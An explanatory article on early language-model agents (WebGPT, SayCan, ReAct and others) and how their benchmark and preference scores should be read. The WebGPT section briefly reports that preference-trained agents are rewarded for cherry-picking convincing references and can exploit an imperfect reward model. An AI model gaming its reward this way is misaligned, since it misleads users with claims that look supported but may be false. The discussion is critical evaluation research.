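# What language-model agents could do before ChatGPT: measured results and weaknesses, 2021–2022

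## Language models that act, and how their success was measured

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly receives an observation and chooses the next action, until it stops or reaches a limit. The observation might be the text of a web page, and the action a click, a search or an order to a robot. Between December 2021 and October 2022, research groups at OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Princeton University and the start-up Adept presented five systems of roughly this kind. WebGPT answered questions by browsing the web. SayCan directed a robot in an office kitchen. Gato was a single network that played video games, controlled a robot arm and captioned pictures. ACT-1 operated a web browser. ReAct looked up facts, played a text game set in a household and bought items on a simulated shopping site.

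The groups tested their systems in very different ways, so a score of 60% can mean one thing for one system and something quite different for another. To interpret the results, readers need to know what the models were, how they came to take actions, and what each score measures.

### The model underneath

A language model estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one). A program can generate text by repeatedly adding a likely token and running the model again. It can also calculate the probability of a given phrase by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in it. SayCan uses this second method to rank a fixed list of phrases, such as "pick up the sponge", so its model doesn't have to compose commands.

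Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text without being trained for a particular task. WebGPT is built on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A filtered crawl of the web supplied 60% of the training mix, and the rest came from other web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which limits how much instruction and history an agent built on it can use at each step. SayCan and ReAct mainly used PaLM, a Google model whose largest version has 540 billion parameters.

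### From text to action

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put the agent's loop in compact notation. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and takes an action a_t. Its choice depends on the context c_t, the record of everything so far:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

An agent chooses actions according to a policy, π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each action a_t in context c_t. In a language-model agent, the model supplies the policy. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations, thoughts and actions in one attempt.

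*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an example of this loop. A program writes out the question, the text at the current position on the page and a few other details. The model replies with one command from a short list: run a Bing search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage or finish. The program carries out the command and writes a new description. Text that matches no command has no effect but still counts towards the limit on actions, which was 100 in the main tests. Browsing stops when the model reaches that limit, issues the command to finish or has collected the maximum length of quotations. The model then writes its answer from those quotations. WebGPT starts each step with a fresh context, so it has access only to what the written description records, whereas an agent that followed Yao and colleagues' notation literally would keep the whole history.

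SayCan fits the definition more loosely. It picks a skill, the robot attempts it, and the system picks again. But Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* that the system gets feedback from the room only through estimates of which skills are likely to succeed at that moment. If the robot drops a can, that information may never reach the language model.

### Changing the weights

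A model pre-trained only on ordinary text cannot operate WebGPT's browser, because it has not learned the format of the browser's commands. One remedy is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on examples of a specific task. Brown and colleagues wrote that this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

The simplest version for an agent is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict what a human demonstrator did next. Nakano and colleagues collected around 6,000 recorded demonstrations of people answering questions in the same text-based browser, and used each command a person issued as the correct output for that step. A model trained this way learns the demonstrators' format and habits but is unlikely to perform much better than they did.

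To measure which answers were better, the researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons, in each of which a person judged one of two answers to the same question better or both equally good. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when they differ by one point.

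Reinforcement learning then lets the agent attempt the task and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. WebGPT's reward combined the reward model's score at the end of the episode with a penalty for drifting away from the behaviour-cloned model. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human judgement, so an agent optimised too hard against it can score highly with answers people would not prefer. The main WebGPT tests used best-of-n instead of reinforcement learning, which means producing n complete attempts and keeping the one the reward model ranks highest. SayCan also uses behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning, but for the robot's movements and the estimates of their success, while the language model that plans keeps its original weights.

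### Putting examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting places a few worked examples, called exemplars, in the model's input without changing the model's weights. For translation, the input might contain several English sentences with their French versions, followed by an English sentence to translate. Brown and colleagues could typically fit 10 to 100 exemplars into GPT-3's input.

How much exemplars help varies a lot by task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, they raised GPT-3's accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2%. On WebQuestions, they raised it from 14.4% to 41.5%. Brown and colleagues suggest that this larger gain may be because the style of the WebQuestions questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model. They leave open whether a model learns a new task from its exemplars or recognises one from its pre-training.

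An exemplar for an agent can be an entire trajectory, including observations, written out by a person. ReAct needed only one to six of them per prompt, which takes far less work than collecting thousands of demonstrations. But the exemplars are long, and Yao and colleagues note that complex tasks can require more of them than fit in the input.

Chain-of-thought prompting adds intermediate reasoning to each example in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a problem about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary example gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first shows that two cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to solve a new problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after the ordinary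 example, but after the chain-of-thought example it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

Wei and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers. The benefit disappeared when the model printed a row of dots instead of reasoning, and when the reasoning came after the answer. Gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones produced fluent but illogical chains of reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the technique a standard prompting approach and cites a rise from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

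ReAct applies the idea to agents by letting the model write such reasoning between actions. These thoughts don't change the environment, but they become part of the context and so can influence the next action.

### The systems by date

Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), published on 14 September, announced a model that worked through a Chrome extension. Unlike the rest of the evidence, it consisted of a series of sped-up videos and gave no success rates.

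The period ends with ChatGPT, which OpenAI (2022) introduced as a free research preview. Willison (2023) quotes a press account that dates the launch to 30 November and attributes to OpenAI's president the figure of a million users within five days. At release, ChatGPT held conversations but did not browse or operate anything, so it marks the end of the period and is not counted as a sixth case.

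| Date | System | Base model | Environment | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT (OpenAI) | GPT-3, fine-tuned | Text-based browser on the live web | Human preference; truthfulness ratings |
| April 2022 | SayCan (Google, Everyday Robots) | Mainly PaLM 540B, prompted | Mock and real office kitchens | Human ratings of plans and executions |
| May 2022 | Gato (DeepMind) | Its own network, trained on 604 tasks | Games, robot control, images and text | Task scores in simulators and on a real robot arm |
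| 14 September 2022 | ACT-1 (Adept) | Not named | Chrome browser | Demos only |
| October 2022 | ReAct (Princeton, Google) | Mainly PaLM 540B, prompted | Wikipedia lookup, text household, simulated shop | Exact match, label accuracy, task success |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | End point of the period | Conversation | None as an agent |

### What each score counts

**Human preference rate.** Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Nakano and colleagues count a tie as half a win. Suppose raters prefer the system's answer in 40 of 100 pairs, prefer the other in 40 and call 20 equal: the system's rate is 50%. That means the raters had no overall preference between the two sources. It does not mean that half the answers were correct, since both sources could be excellent or both poor. Everything depends on who wrote the competing answers. WebGPT faced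 its own human demonstrators in one test and the highest-voted answers from Reddit users in another, and the same percentage would mean different things in each. Against the demonstrators 50% has a special interest, because one would not expect pure imitation to do better than the people it imitates. (It might, Nakano and colleagues allow, if the copy were less erratic than the originals.)

**Plan and execution success.** A robot can fail because it chose the wrong steps or because its gripper missed an object, so Ahn and colleagues report two rates. The plan success rate is the share of instructions for which the robot chose the right steps, whether or not it carried them out. The execution success rate is the share it fulfilled. Three people judged each case, and two had to agree that it succeeded. The gap between the rates roughly indicates how often the robot's physical skills caused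 it to fail.

**Exact match** counts an answer as correct only if it has the same wording as the reference answer after simple clean-up. It is easy to compute and doesn't depend on a rater's judgment, but it errs in both directions. Yao and colleagues read a sample of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and found that 29% were correct answers worded differently from the reference. Among the sampled successes, 6% relied on invented facts or reasoning. Exact match is therefore decent for comparing methods on the same questions, but it is a poor estimate of how often a reader would accept the answer.

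Some agents were tested in simulators, where software checks whether the agent reached its goal. ReAct was tested on ALFWorld, a simulated household, in 134 games that had not appeared in training, with goals such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. WebShop, a simulated shop, used 500 shopping instructions. Its average score gives partial credit for each desired attribute of the product, while its success rate counts only purchases that have all of them. If an agent is asked for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish but buys one with drawers in oak, it earns part of the score but fails the task. The success rate is closer to what a customer would care about.

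### Margins of error, capability and brittleness

All of these rates come from a limited number of attempts, so chance affects them. Ahn and colleagues used 101 instructions in families of 11 to 15, so in a family of 15 one instruction shifts the rate by almost 7 points. If a robot completes 11 of 15 (73%), the 95% Wilson interval, a standard calculation, puts the plausible range for its underlying success rate at 48% to 89%. For 73 out of 100, the range is still 64% to 81%. Even a perfect score on 15 instructions is limited evidence, since a robot that fails one time in five would still complete all 15 in about one test out of 28. For rates near 50%, the margin is roughly 1/√n either way, where n is the number of attempts. That is about 26 points for 15 attempts, 10 for 100 and 4.5 for 500. The error bars Nakano and colleagues report span one standard error on each side, and a 95% margin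 would be about twice as wide. None of these margins account for the choice of tasks. If the instructions were unusually easy, the measured rate would be too high, and running more of the same kind would not fix that.

Capability here means what a system does under test conditions, which is narrower than what it can do in general. Brown and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model's benchmark score may exaggerate its real ability at the underlying task, even when the score is nominally at human level. Their own tests were also affected by a filtering bug that left some test material in GPT-3's training data, though they judged the effect to be small on most datasets.

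Brittleness is how far performance falls when conditions change slightly. SayCan was tested in the mock kitchen where the robot's skills were trained and in the real kitchen it copied. In the real kitchen, execution success was 14 points lower and plan success 3 points lower, though with 101 instructions in each kitchen, the 3-point drop could easily be due to chance. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with GPT-3 on SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, in which reordering the examples in the prompt moved accuracy between 54.3%, close to guessing, and 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. Their own chain-of-thought prompts were less brittle on arithmetic. Results varied with who had written the reasoning, but every version clearly beat prompts without it.

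## WebGPT: answers compared with those of human demonstrators and Reddit users

WebGPT answers a question in a paragraph or two and supports the answer with passages quoted from web pages. Most of its training and test questions came from ELI5, a dataset taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". These questions have many good answers, so they can't be scored by exact match with a reference answer. Nakano and colleagues instead asked people to compare WebGPT's answers with human ones. Raters preferred the answers from the best version of WebGPT to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

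The researchers took the first result as a sign of "human-level usage of the text-based browser". The strength of that claim depends on how the system produced its answers and what the raters looked for.

### From question to answer

One question, which the researchers picked at random from the ELI5 test set, is why people decided that certain words were "bad". To make web pages readable for the model, a program reduces each page to its main text, numbers the links, replaces pictures with their written descriptions and converts PDFs. It also removes links to Reddit and Quora, where the model might find an answer to copy, and blocks pages that share ten consecutive words with the question.

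At each step the model picks one of ten commands. It can search, follow a link, find a phrase, quote a passage, scroll down, scroll up, jump to the top of the page, return to the previous page, stop browsing and write its answer, or skip the question as nonsensical or controversial. The model starts every step with a fresh context, so the written description of the page it receives includes a summary of its past actions. The human demonstrators didn't get this summary because they could remember what they had done.

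When the model quotes a passage, the program checks that the text is on the page and saves it with the page's title and domain. WebGPT therefore can't invent a quotation, but it can misreport what the quotation means because it writes the final answer in its own words.

For the question about bad words, WebGPT collected five quotations from the websites of Vermont Public Radio, a University of Virginia news service and the language-learning company Babbel. Its answer said that each word has its own history, but that "bad" words tend to concern bodily functions or insults about, for example, religion or skin colour. A human demonstrator's answer covered obscenity law and the origins of some racial insults. The highest-voted Reddit answer to this question recommended a podcast, so it would have been easy to improve on.

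### Training data and the 64 attempts

The human data came from 56 contractors, most with a university degree, and five of them supplied about half of it. Each of the roughly 6,200 demonstrations took around 15 minutes and each of the about 21,500 comparisons took around 10, for a total of more than 5,000 hours. 92% of the demonstration questions and 98% of the comparison questions came from ELI5.

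In a full comparison, the contractor rated how trustworthy each answer's references were, marked how well they supported each claim, and then gave an overall verdict. The instructions put unsupported information first among the criteria, followed by whether the answer dealt with the core question, and then by additional helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material. The reward model was trained only on the overall verdict, and most of the intermediate steps were optional 90% of the time.

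With best-of-64, the reward model chooses among 64 complete attempts, each with its own searches, quotations and answer. At up to 100 actions per attempt, a single answer can take as many as 6,400 browser actions. (This is an early use of retries as a remedy for errors.)

Raters preferred best-of-64 answers to single attempts by the behaviour-cloned model 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the behaviour-cloned model's only 58% of the time, and adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 selection brought little further benefit.

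Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. The web is unpredictable, and a system with 64 attempts can visit many more sites and evaluate afterwards which were useful. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's attempts more alike, so there is less variety to choose from. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from behaviour-cloned and best-of-n systems, which may have made its scores easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

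More data helped less. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the reward score by about 0.13 points, which means that people prefer the better model's answer only about 53% of the time.

### Two preference tests with different rules

In the test against the demonstrators, both answers included references, and the raters followed the same detailed procedure used to collect the training comparisons. The demonstrators had worked under very similar instructions, so their answers and the model's were meant to meet the same criteria.

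For the Reddit test, the researchers removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers, because Reddit answers rarely have any. To get closer to the opinion of an ordinary reader, they hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed criteria and gave them short instructions to judge which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would be more useful to the person asking.

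Nakano and colleagues put more trust in the 56% preference for WebGPT's answers over human demonstrators' than in the 69% preference over Reddit users'. The Reddit comparison left out references, so raters had to check facts with a search engine, which often takes expertise. The instructions were short, which left it unclear what the raters valued. WebGPT's style also differs from that of a Reddit post, so raters could often have told the two apart. People asking on Reddit may want something different, an original and simplified explanation, and many questions on the forum only ever get a few careless replies. Some Reddit answers also relied on links that the raters were told not to open.

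The 56% has its own difficulties. Two contractors who judged the same pair agreed 73% of the time, where a tie against a clear preference counted as half an agreement. Guessing would give roughly 50%. Suppose that every pair has one better answer and that each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, so p ≈ 0.84

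Random mistakes of this kind pull every preference rate towards 50%, so on their own they would shrink the measured size of a real lead but not create one. If WebGPT had the better answer in a share q of the pairs, the expected rate would be 0.84q + 0.16(1 − q), and an observed 56% would correspond to a q of about 59%.

However, that calculation treats all disagreement as error. If one rater values brevity and another values detail, neither verdict is an error, and the result depends on who does the rating. This is a concern because five people supplied about half of the data.

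The number of comparisons matters too. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) used test data from the WebGPT team, including 637 comparisons between a demonstrator's answer and an answer from one of three WebGPT set-ups, presumably the three model sizes. If each set-up accounts for about a third of these, the 95% margin for each is around 7 points either way, so a rate of 56% is compatible with no advantage. The demonstrators' answers won 61% of the 637 comparisons, so the smaller models probably did clearly worse than the demonstrators.

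### The earlier 23%

Nakano and colleagues compared their 69% with a rate of 23% from nine months earlier. The earlier figure comes from *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021), whose system then led the public leaderboard for ELI5. Volunteers preferred that system's answer in 14% of cases and the Reddit answer in 68%, and called 18% ties. Counting each tie as half a preference gives 23%.

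The improvement is too large to be due to chance, but browsing is only one of many things that changed. The older system had 486 million parameters, while WebGPT had 175 billion, and the raters and instructions were also different.

A second experiment by Krishna and colleagues matters more for interpreting WebGPT. Their system was supposed to base its answers on relevant passages from Wikipedia. They replaced those passages with random ones and asked people to compare the two sets of answers. With one setting of the model, raters chose the answers written with relevant passages 40% of the time and those written with random passages 33% of the time. With another setting, raters preferred the answers written with random passages, 37% to 31%. The system had topped the ranking while hardly using its sources.

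One reason was that at least 81% of a set of validation questions had a close paraphrase in the training data, so the model could often reproduce an answer from that data. Most of the raters were computer science students who said they often didn't know the subject well enough to judge whether an answer was correct.

WebGPT was trained on far fewer ELI5 questions, which makes this kind of memorising less likely, though GPT-3's pre-training data may have included some of the Reddit threads. Finding out whether browsing helped requires comparing the same model with and without it.

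### Short questions with checkable answers

Nakano and colleagues made such a comparison on TriviaQA, the set of general-knowledge questions. They used a single attempt by the behaviour-cloned model, without best-of-n, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3 on 256 questions to turn WebGPT's long answer into a short one. This combination reached 69.5% exact match. GPT-3 fine-tuned in the same way but without WebGPT's output reached 58.7%. On questions with no overlap with the TriviaQA training set, the rates were 52.4% and 39.0%. (The higher scores that Brown and colleagues reported for GPT-3 on TriviaQA came from prompting with exemplars, so they don't belong in this comparison.)

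Browsing raised scores on factual questions by 11 to 13 points. The best specialised system at the time scored 70.5% overall with much less computation, but WebGPT was trained mainly to write long explanations.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and politics, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Models that imitate text from the web tend to repeat these misconceptions. In the original tests, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful.

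The benchmark measures both how often answers are truthful and how often they are both truthful and informative, because an answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. The best WebGPT model gave truthful answers 75% of the time and answers that were both truthful and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 on both measures, and WebGPT's combined score rose with model size, while GPT-3's did not. GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged caution answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. Some of WebGPT's answers were uninformative because the researchers cut answers down to 50 tokens and then deleted unfinished sentences, which left about 3% of the answers empty.

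A quarter of WebGPT's answers to these questions were still false. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it sensibly replied that you might cut yourself, but it also said that the power of thought can make a wish come true, citing an unreliable source. Nakano and colleagues attributed such errors to the difference between TruthfulQA and the ELI5 questions WebGPT was trained on. Trick questions about myths lead to pages that promote the myths, and the model had little training in distinguishing these pages from more reliable ones.

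### Supported claims and true claims

The contractors who judged WebGPT's answers checked whether each claim was backed by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. They did not have to find out whether the claims were true, because checking a technical claim from scratch is slow and subjective. Checking it against a quoted passage is fairly quick and gives more consistent ratings.

WebGPT chooses the passages that raters see. If ten studies disagree about a drug and it quotes only the two favourable ones, a rater who sees only those two will correctly mark the claim that the drug works as supported. Training on such ratings rewards an agent for choosing references that raters find convincing, and Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages cherry-picking.

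WebGPT tended to accept a question's assumptions. The WebGPT paper reports a small experiment that asked about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, each in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming way. An affirming question might be "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, though 60 questions were too few to be sure. The models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on this.

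Another test used a neutral question, "What does a wedding look like?" Of 64 answers, 20 contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on a specific culture other than American.

The clearest evidence that a supported answer can still be false comes from a rival system, DeepMind's GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues presented in March 2022 in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. GopherCite has 280 billion parameters but browses less than WebGPT. It sends the user's question to Google unchanged, reads long extracts from the results and gives an answer with one exact quotation. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to support it.

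GopherCite met both conditions on 80% of a set of 115 factual questions and 67% of a set of 121 ELI5 questions. On TruthfulQA it met them 59.3% of the time, but only 22.2% of the same answers were truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quotation is real and, in a sense, supports the answer. A better answer would have been hard to support, because few people write that energy drinks don't make wings grow.

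WebGPT's 54% on the combined measure is much higher than GopherCite's score, but the two groups used different rating procedures. GopherCite was also at a disadvantage because it had to back every answer with a single quotation.

GopherCite could decline to answer questions, a useful feature that WebGPT offered only in a limited form. Menick and colleagues could set a minimum reward score below which the system replied "I don't know". When it declined about 30% of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest was about 90% on the factual questions, up from 80%, and about 80% on ELI5, up from 67%.

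If the system had to answer 100 factual questions, it would give about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. With the option to decline, it would give about 63 good answers, 7 bad ones and 30 refusals. The threshold removes 13 bad answers but also 17 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. WebGPT could skip a question as nonsensical or controversial, and some of its demonstrations avoided a direct answer, but its operators had no comparable setting to adjust.

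### What raters notice

To study how people with relevant knowledge judge long answers, Xu and colleagues hired 13 experts in seven fields, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The experts compared upvoted Reddit answers with answers from a later version of GPT-3 that had no browser and no sources; they did not evaluate WebGPT. They preferred the GPT-3 answers 61.8% of the time. The rate ranged from 90% in law and economics to 24% in history, where the questions were the most complex and the human answers the longest.

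This makes WebGPT's 69% look less like a result about research on the web. A model that looked nothing up came fairly close to it, so fluent writing may account for a good part of WebGPT's lead over Reddit. The questions, raters and models were all different, though, and the comparison is only suggestive. Preference rates against Reddit answers depend heavily on which answers the researchers choose and who judges them:

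| System | Reddit answers it faced | Raters | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues' system | Longest reference answer | Volunteers, mostly computer science students | 23% |
| WebGPT, best-of-64 | Highest-voted answer | New contractors with short instructions | 69% |
| GopherCite | Top answer, only where it contained a link | Contractors | 42.9% |
| GPT-3 without browsing | Highly upvoted answer | Experts in seven fields | 61.8% |

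GopherCite's lower rate partly reflects stronger opponents, because Reddit users who add links tend to write better answers.

Xu and colleagues also read 50 of their experts' written explanations and 50 from WebGPT's contractors. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, and the contractors 20 times. Experts treated completeness as decisive 12 times, and contractors 6 times. The contractors more often cared about conciseness and specific details. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

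Some of this gap may come from the form. The experts answered direct questions about factual errors and missing points, whereas the contractors' comments were optional and much shorter. But the contractors did mostly check claims against the references supplied, which is a poor way to find what an answer has left out.

Two experts agreed on only about 80% of pairs, slightly above the 73% for WebGPT's contractors. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the experts' choice 68% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that a single overall score isn't meaningful for long answers and recommend separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) likewise criticizes both WebGPT's data and Xu and colleagues' data because an overall preference doesn't show which parts of an answer are wrong.

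The problem persisted after 2021. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users of AI models that search the web preferred answers with more citations. Citations unrelated to the claim helped almost as much as ones that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in a statistical model of users' choices). A company that trained its system only on such preferences would have little reason to make the citations accurate.

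Recent measurements suggest that cited pages often don't support the statements that cite them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results, all on medical topics. An automated judge found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. The judge was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Even at the top of that range, almost a third of the cited statements lack adequate support. The result covers only one product and one subject.

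An answer can also be right without support. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports on a test that the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times. With the Gemini 3 model, 91% of the Overviews were correct, but the linked sources did not confirm 56% of the correct ones. Google disputes the study, and Oumi used its own model to check the citations, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. These results and GopherCite's "wings" answer, which was supported but false, show that a test of an AI search system has to measure accuracy and support separately.

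### What "human-level" meant

The demonstrators in the 56% comparison were contractors, not specialists. They wrote one answer per question, each in about 15 minutes, using a browser designed for a language model. WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that a reward model, trained on the same kind of ratings, scored highest. The questions came from the dataset WebGPT had trained on.

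With only one attempt per question, WebGPT would probably have lost to the human demonstrators. Raters preferred its best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, which is a lead of 0.24 points on the reward model's scale. They preferred best-of-64 answers to single attempts 68% of the time, a lead of 0.75 points. If the scores add up as the scale assumes, a single attempt trails the demonstrators by about 0.51 points, and raters would prefer it only about 37% of the time. This is a rough estimate from two noisy results, but it suggests that the claim of human-level performance applies only to the model combined with the selection procedure.

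Nakano and colleagues go further in their conclusion and write that their best model "outperforms humans on ELI5". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that, on questions of a familiar kind, these raters liked the selected answers at least about as much as a contractor's single answer. The 56% doesn't measure how many of the answers were correct. The researchers did measure truth on TruthfulQA, where WebGPT scored 75% and people had scored 94%. They worried that users would trust WebGPT too much because its citations made even its mistakes look authoritative.

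## SayCan: planning and execution in a mock and a real kitchen

SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues first released in April 2022, uses a language model to rank the skills in a robot's skill library, a fixed set of low-level behaviours. A separate affordance score estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's current state. Because the language model only ranks skills by name, it avoids replies that are little use to the robot. A language model answering freely may respond to "I spilled my drink, can you help?" by apologising or by suggesting a vacuum cleaner that the kitchen doesn't have.

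The main results come from the paper's August 2022 revision, which uses PaLM as the language model. In a mock kitchen, the system chose the right steps for 84% of 101 instructions and fulfilled 74%. In the real office kitchen that the mock one copied, it chose the right steps for 81% and fulfilled 60%. These rates are easier to interpret than WebGPT's preference rates because they measure whether the robot completed a physical task, such as bringing the user a sponge. How well the robot would do in another kitchen depends on how much the researchers had arranged in advance.

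### Choosing the next skill

The language model's input begins with 17 exemplars. In each one, a person makes a request and a robot replies with a numbered plan. To bring someone an orange, for example, the robot finds it, picks it up, brings it over, puts it down and is done. SayCan then works through a loop:

1. The program adds the user's instruction, and any steps the robot has already taken, to the exemplars.
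2. The language model gives a probability to each skill's name as the next step.
3. An affordance function estimates the probability that each skill would succeed now.
4. The program multiplies the two numbers for each skill and picks the skill with the highest product.
5. The robot attempts that skill, and the program adds its name to the plan.

The word "done" is also on the menu, and the loop ends when it has the highest product. In symbols, the program picks the skill π that maximises

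p(ℓ_π | i, ℓ_1, …, ℓ_{n−1}) × p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

where i is the instruction, ℓ_π is the name of skill π, ℓ_1 to ℓ_{n−1} are the names of the skills chosen so far, s is the current state of the robot and the room, and c_π is the event that the skill succeeds.

Ahn and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that a failed skill makes no progress on the instruction, and that a successful one makes progress with a probability equal to the language model's score. The product is then proportional to the chance that attempting the skill makes progress. The second assumption is only roughly true, because the score is the probability that certain words come next in a text, which depends on wording as well as usefulness. The researchers warn that a misspelt skill name, or "a" instead of "an", can cause problems.

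Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot is in the middle of the room with no sponge in view. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation:

| Skill | Language model's score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Find a coke can | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

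With the language model alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. The affordance score rules this out, so the robot goes to find one. Once it reaches the sponge, the two scores for picking it up might be 0.70 and 0.90, for a product of 0.63. Ahn and colleagues show a real run in which the affordance score overrode the language model in this way. They also show that the robot's choice changes with the request. It brings a sponge if the user asks for something to clean up the spill, and another can of coke if the user asks for a replacement.

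SayCan scores only the next skill, not complete plans, so it can choose a high-scoring skill that leaves the robot unable to finish the task.

### The skills and their scores

Ahn and colleagues proposed 551 skills in seven families, covering 17 objects. The main tests used only the skills for picking things up, putting them down, and finding an object or going to a place. They covered 15 objects and five locations (two counters, a table, a bin and the user's position). The researchers left out skills that are rarely part of a longer task, such as knocking an object over. They also left out opening drawers, because the robot could not yet do it consistently enough.

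To collect training data, people with virtual-reality controllers steered 10 robots through 68,000 demonstrations over 11 months. The robots also made 276,000 attempts on their own, which the researchers filtered for success to add about 12,000 examples. They then used behaviour cloning to train a network that turns a camera image and a skill's name into movements of the robot's arm, gripper and base.

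The affordance scores came from reinforcement learning. Much of the training took place in a simulator, and a second network made the simulator's images more realistic. This type of reinforcement learning produces a value function, which predicts the reward that will follow from the current state. Because an attempt earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, that prediction works as an estimate of the chance of success. The cloned movements succeeded more often than those learned by reinforcement, so SayCan used cloning for the movements and reinforcement learning for the estimates.

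In SayCan's final settings, only the affordance score for picking something up comes from a learned value function. The raw values for this skill ranged from about 0.2, when the object was out of reach, to about 0.5, when the robot succeeded. SayCan therefore rescales each raw value v to (v − 0.2) / 0.3, then sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

The researchers set the other scores by simple rules. The score for going somewhere falls with distance on a scale of 100 metres, so everything in the same kitchen scores close to 1. "Done" always scores 0.1. Putting something down always scores 1, because the researchers relied on the language model to place this step after picking something up. (Elsewhere the paper describes a score for this skill that depends on the state of the gripper, so it isn't certain which rule the tests used.) Another rule stops the robot from repeating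 a skill it has just completed, such as driving to a table it is already next to.

The robot also didn't have to search for objects, because the navigation software already had their locations. "Find a sponge" meant driving to a known position. In a household where people leave things in new places, a robot would first have to locate them, and SayCan's results don't include errors from that step.

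### Seven families of instructions

The researchers drew ideas for the 101 instructions from online workers, people in the office kitchen and existing robotics benchmarks. Each family tests something different. The "nouns" and "verbs" families replace the name of an object or an action with a less direct expression, and the "structured" family spells out the tasks from the "verbs" family in plain terms. The "embodiment" family repeats similar requests from different starting points, for example with the robot already holding the can. These are the results with PaLM:

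| Family | Number | Example | Mock: planned | Mock: executed | Real: planned | Real: executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | Let go of the coke can | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Nouns | 15 | Bring me a fruit | 67% | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Verbs | 15 | Restock the rice chips on the far counter | 100% | 93% | 93% | 73% |
| Structured | 15 | Move the rice chips to the far counter | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
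| Embodiment | 11 | Put the coke can on the far counter (can already in hand) | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
| Crowd-sourced | 15 | Redbull is my favourite drink, can I have one? | 87% | 87% | 73% | 60% |
| Long-horizon | 15 | Throw away my spilled coke, then bring something to clean with | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
| All | 101 | | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

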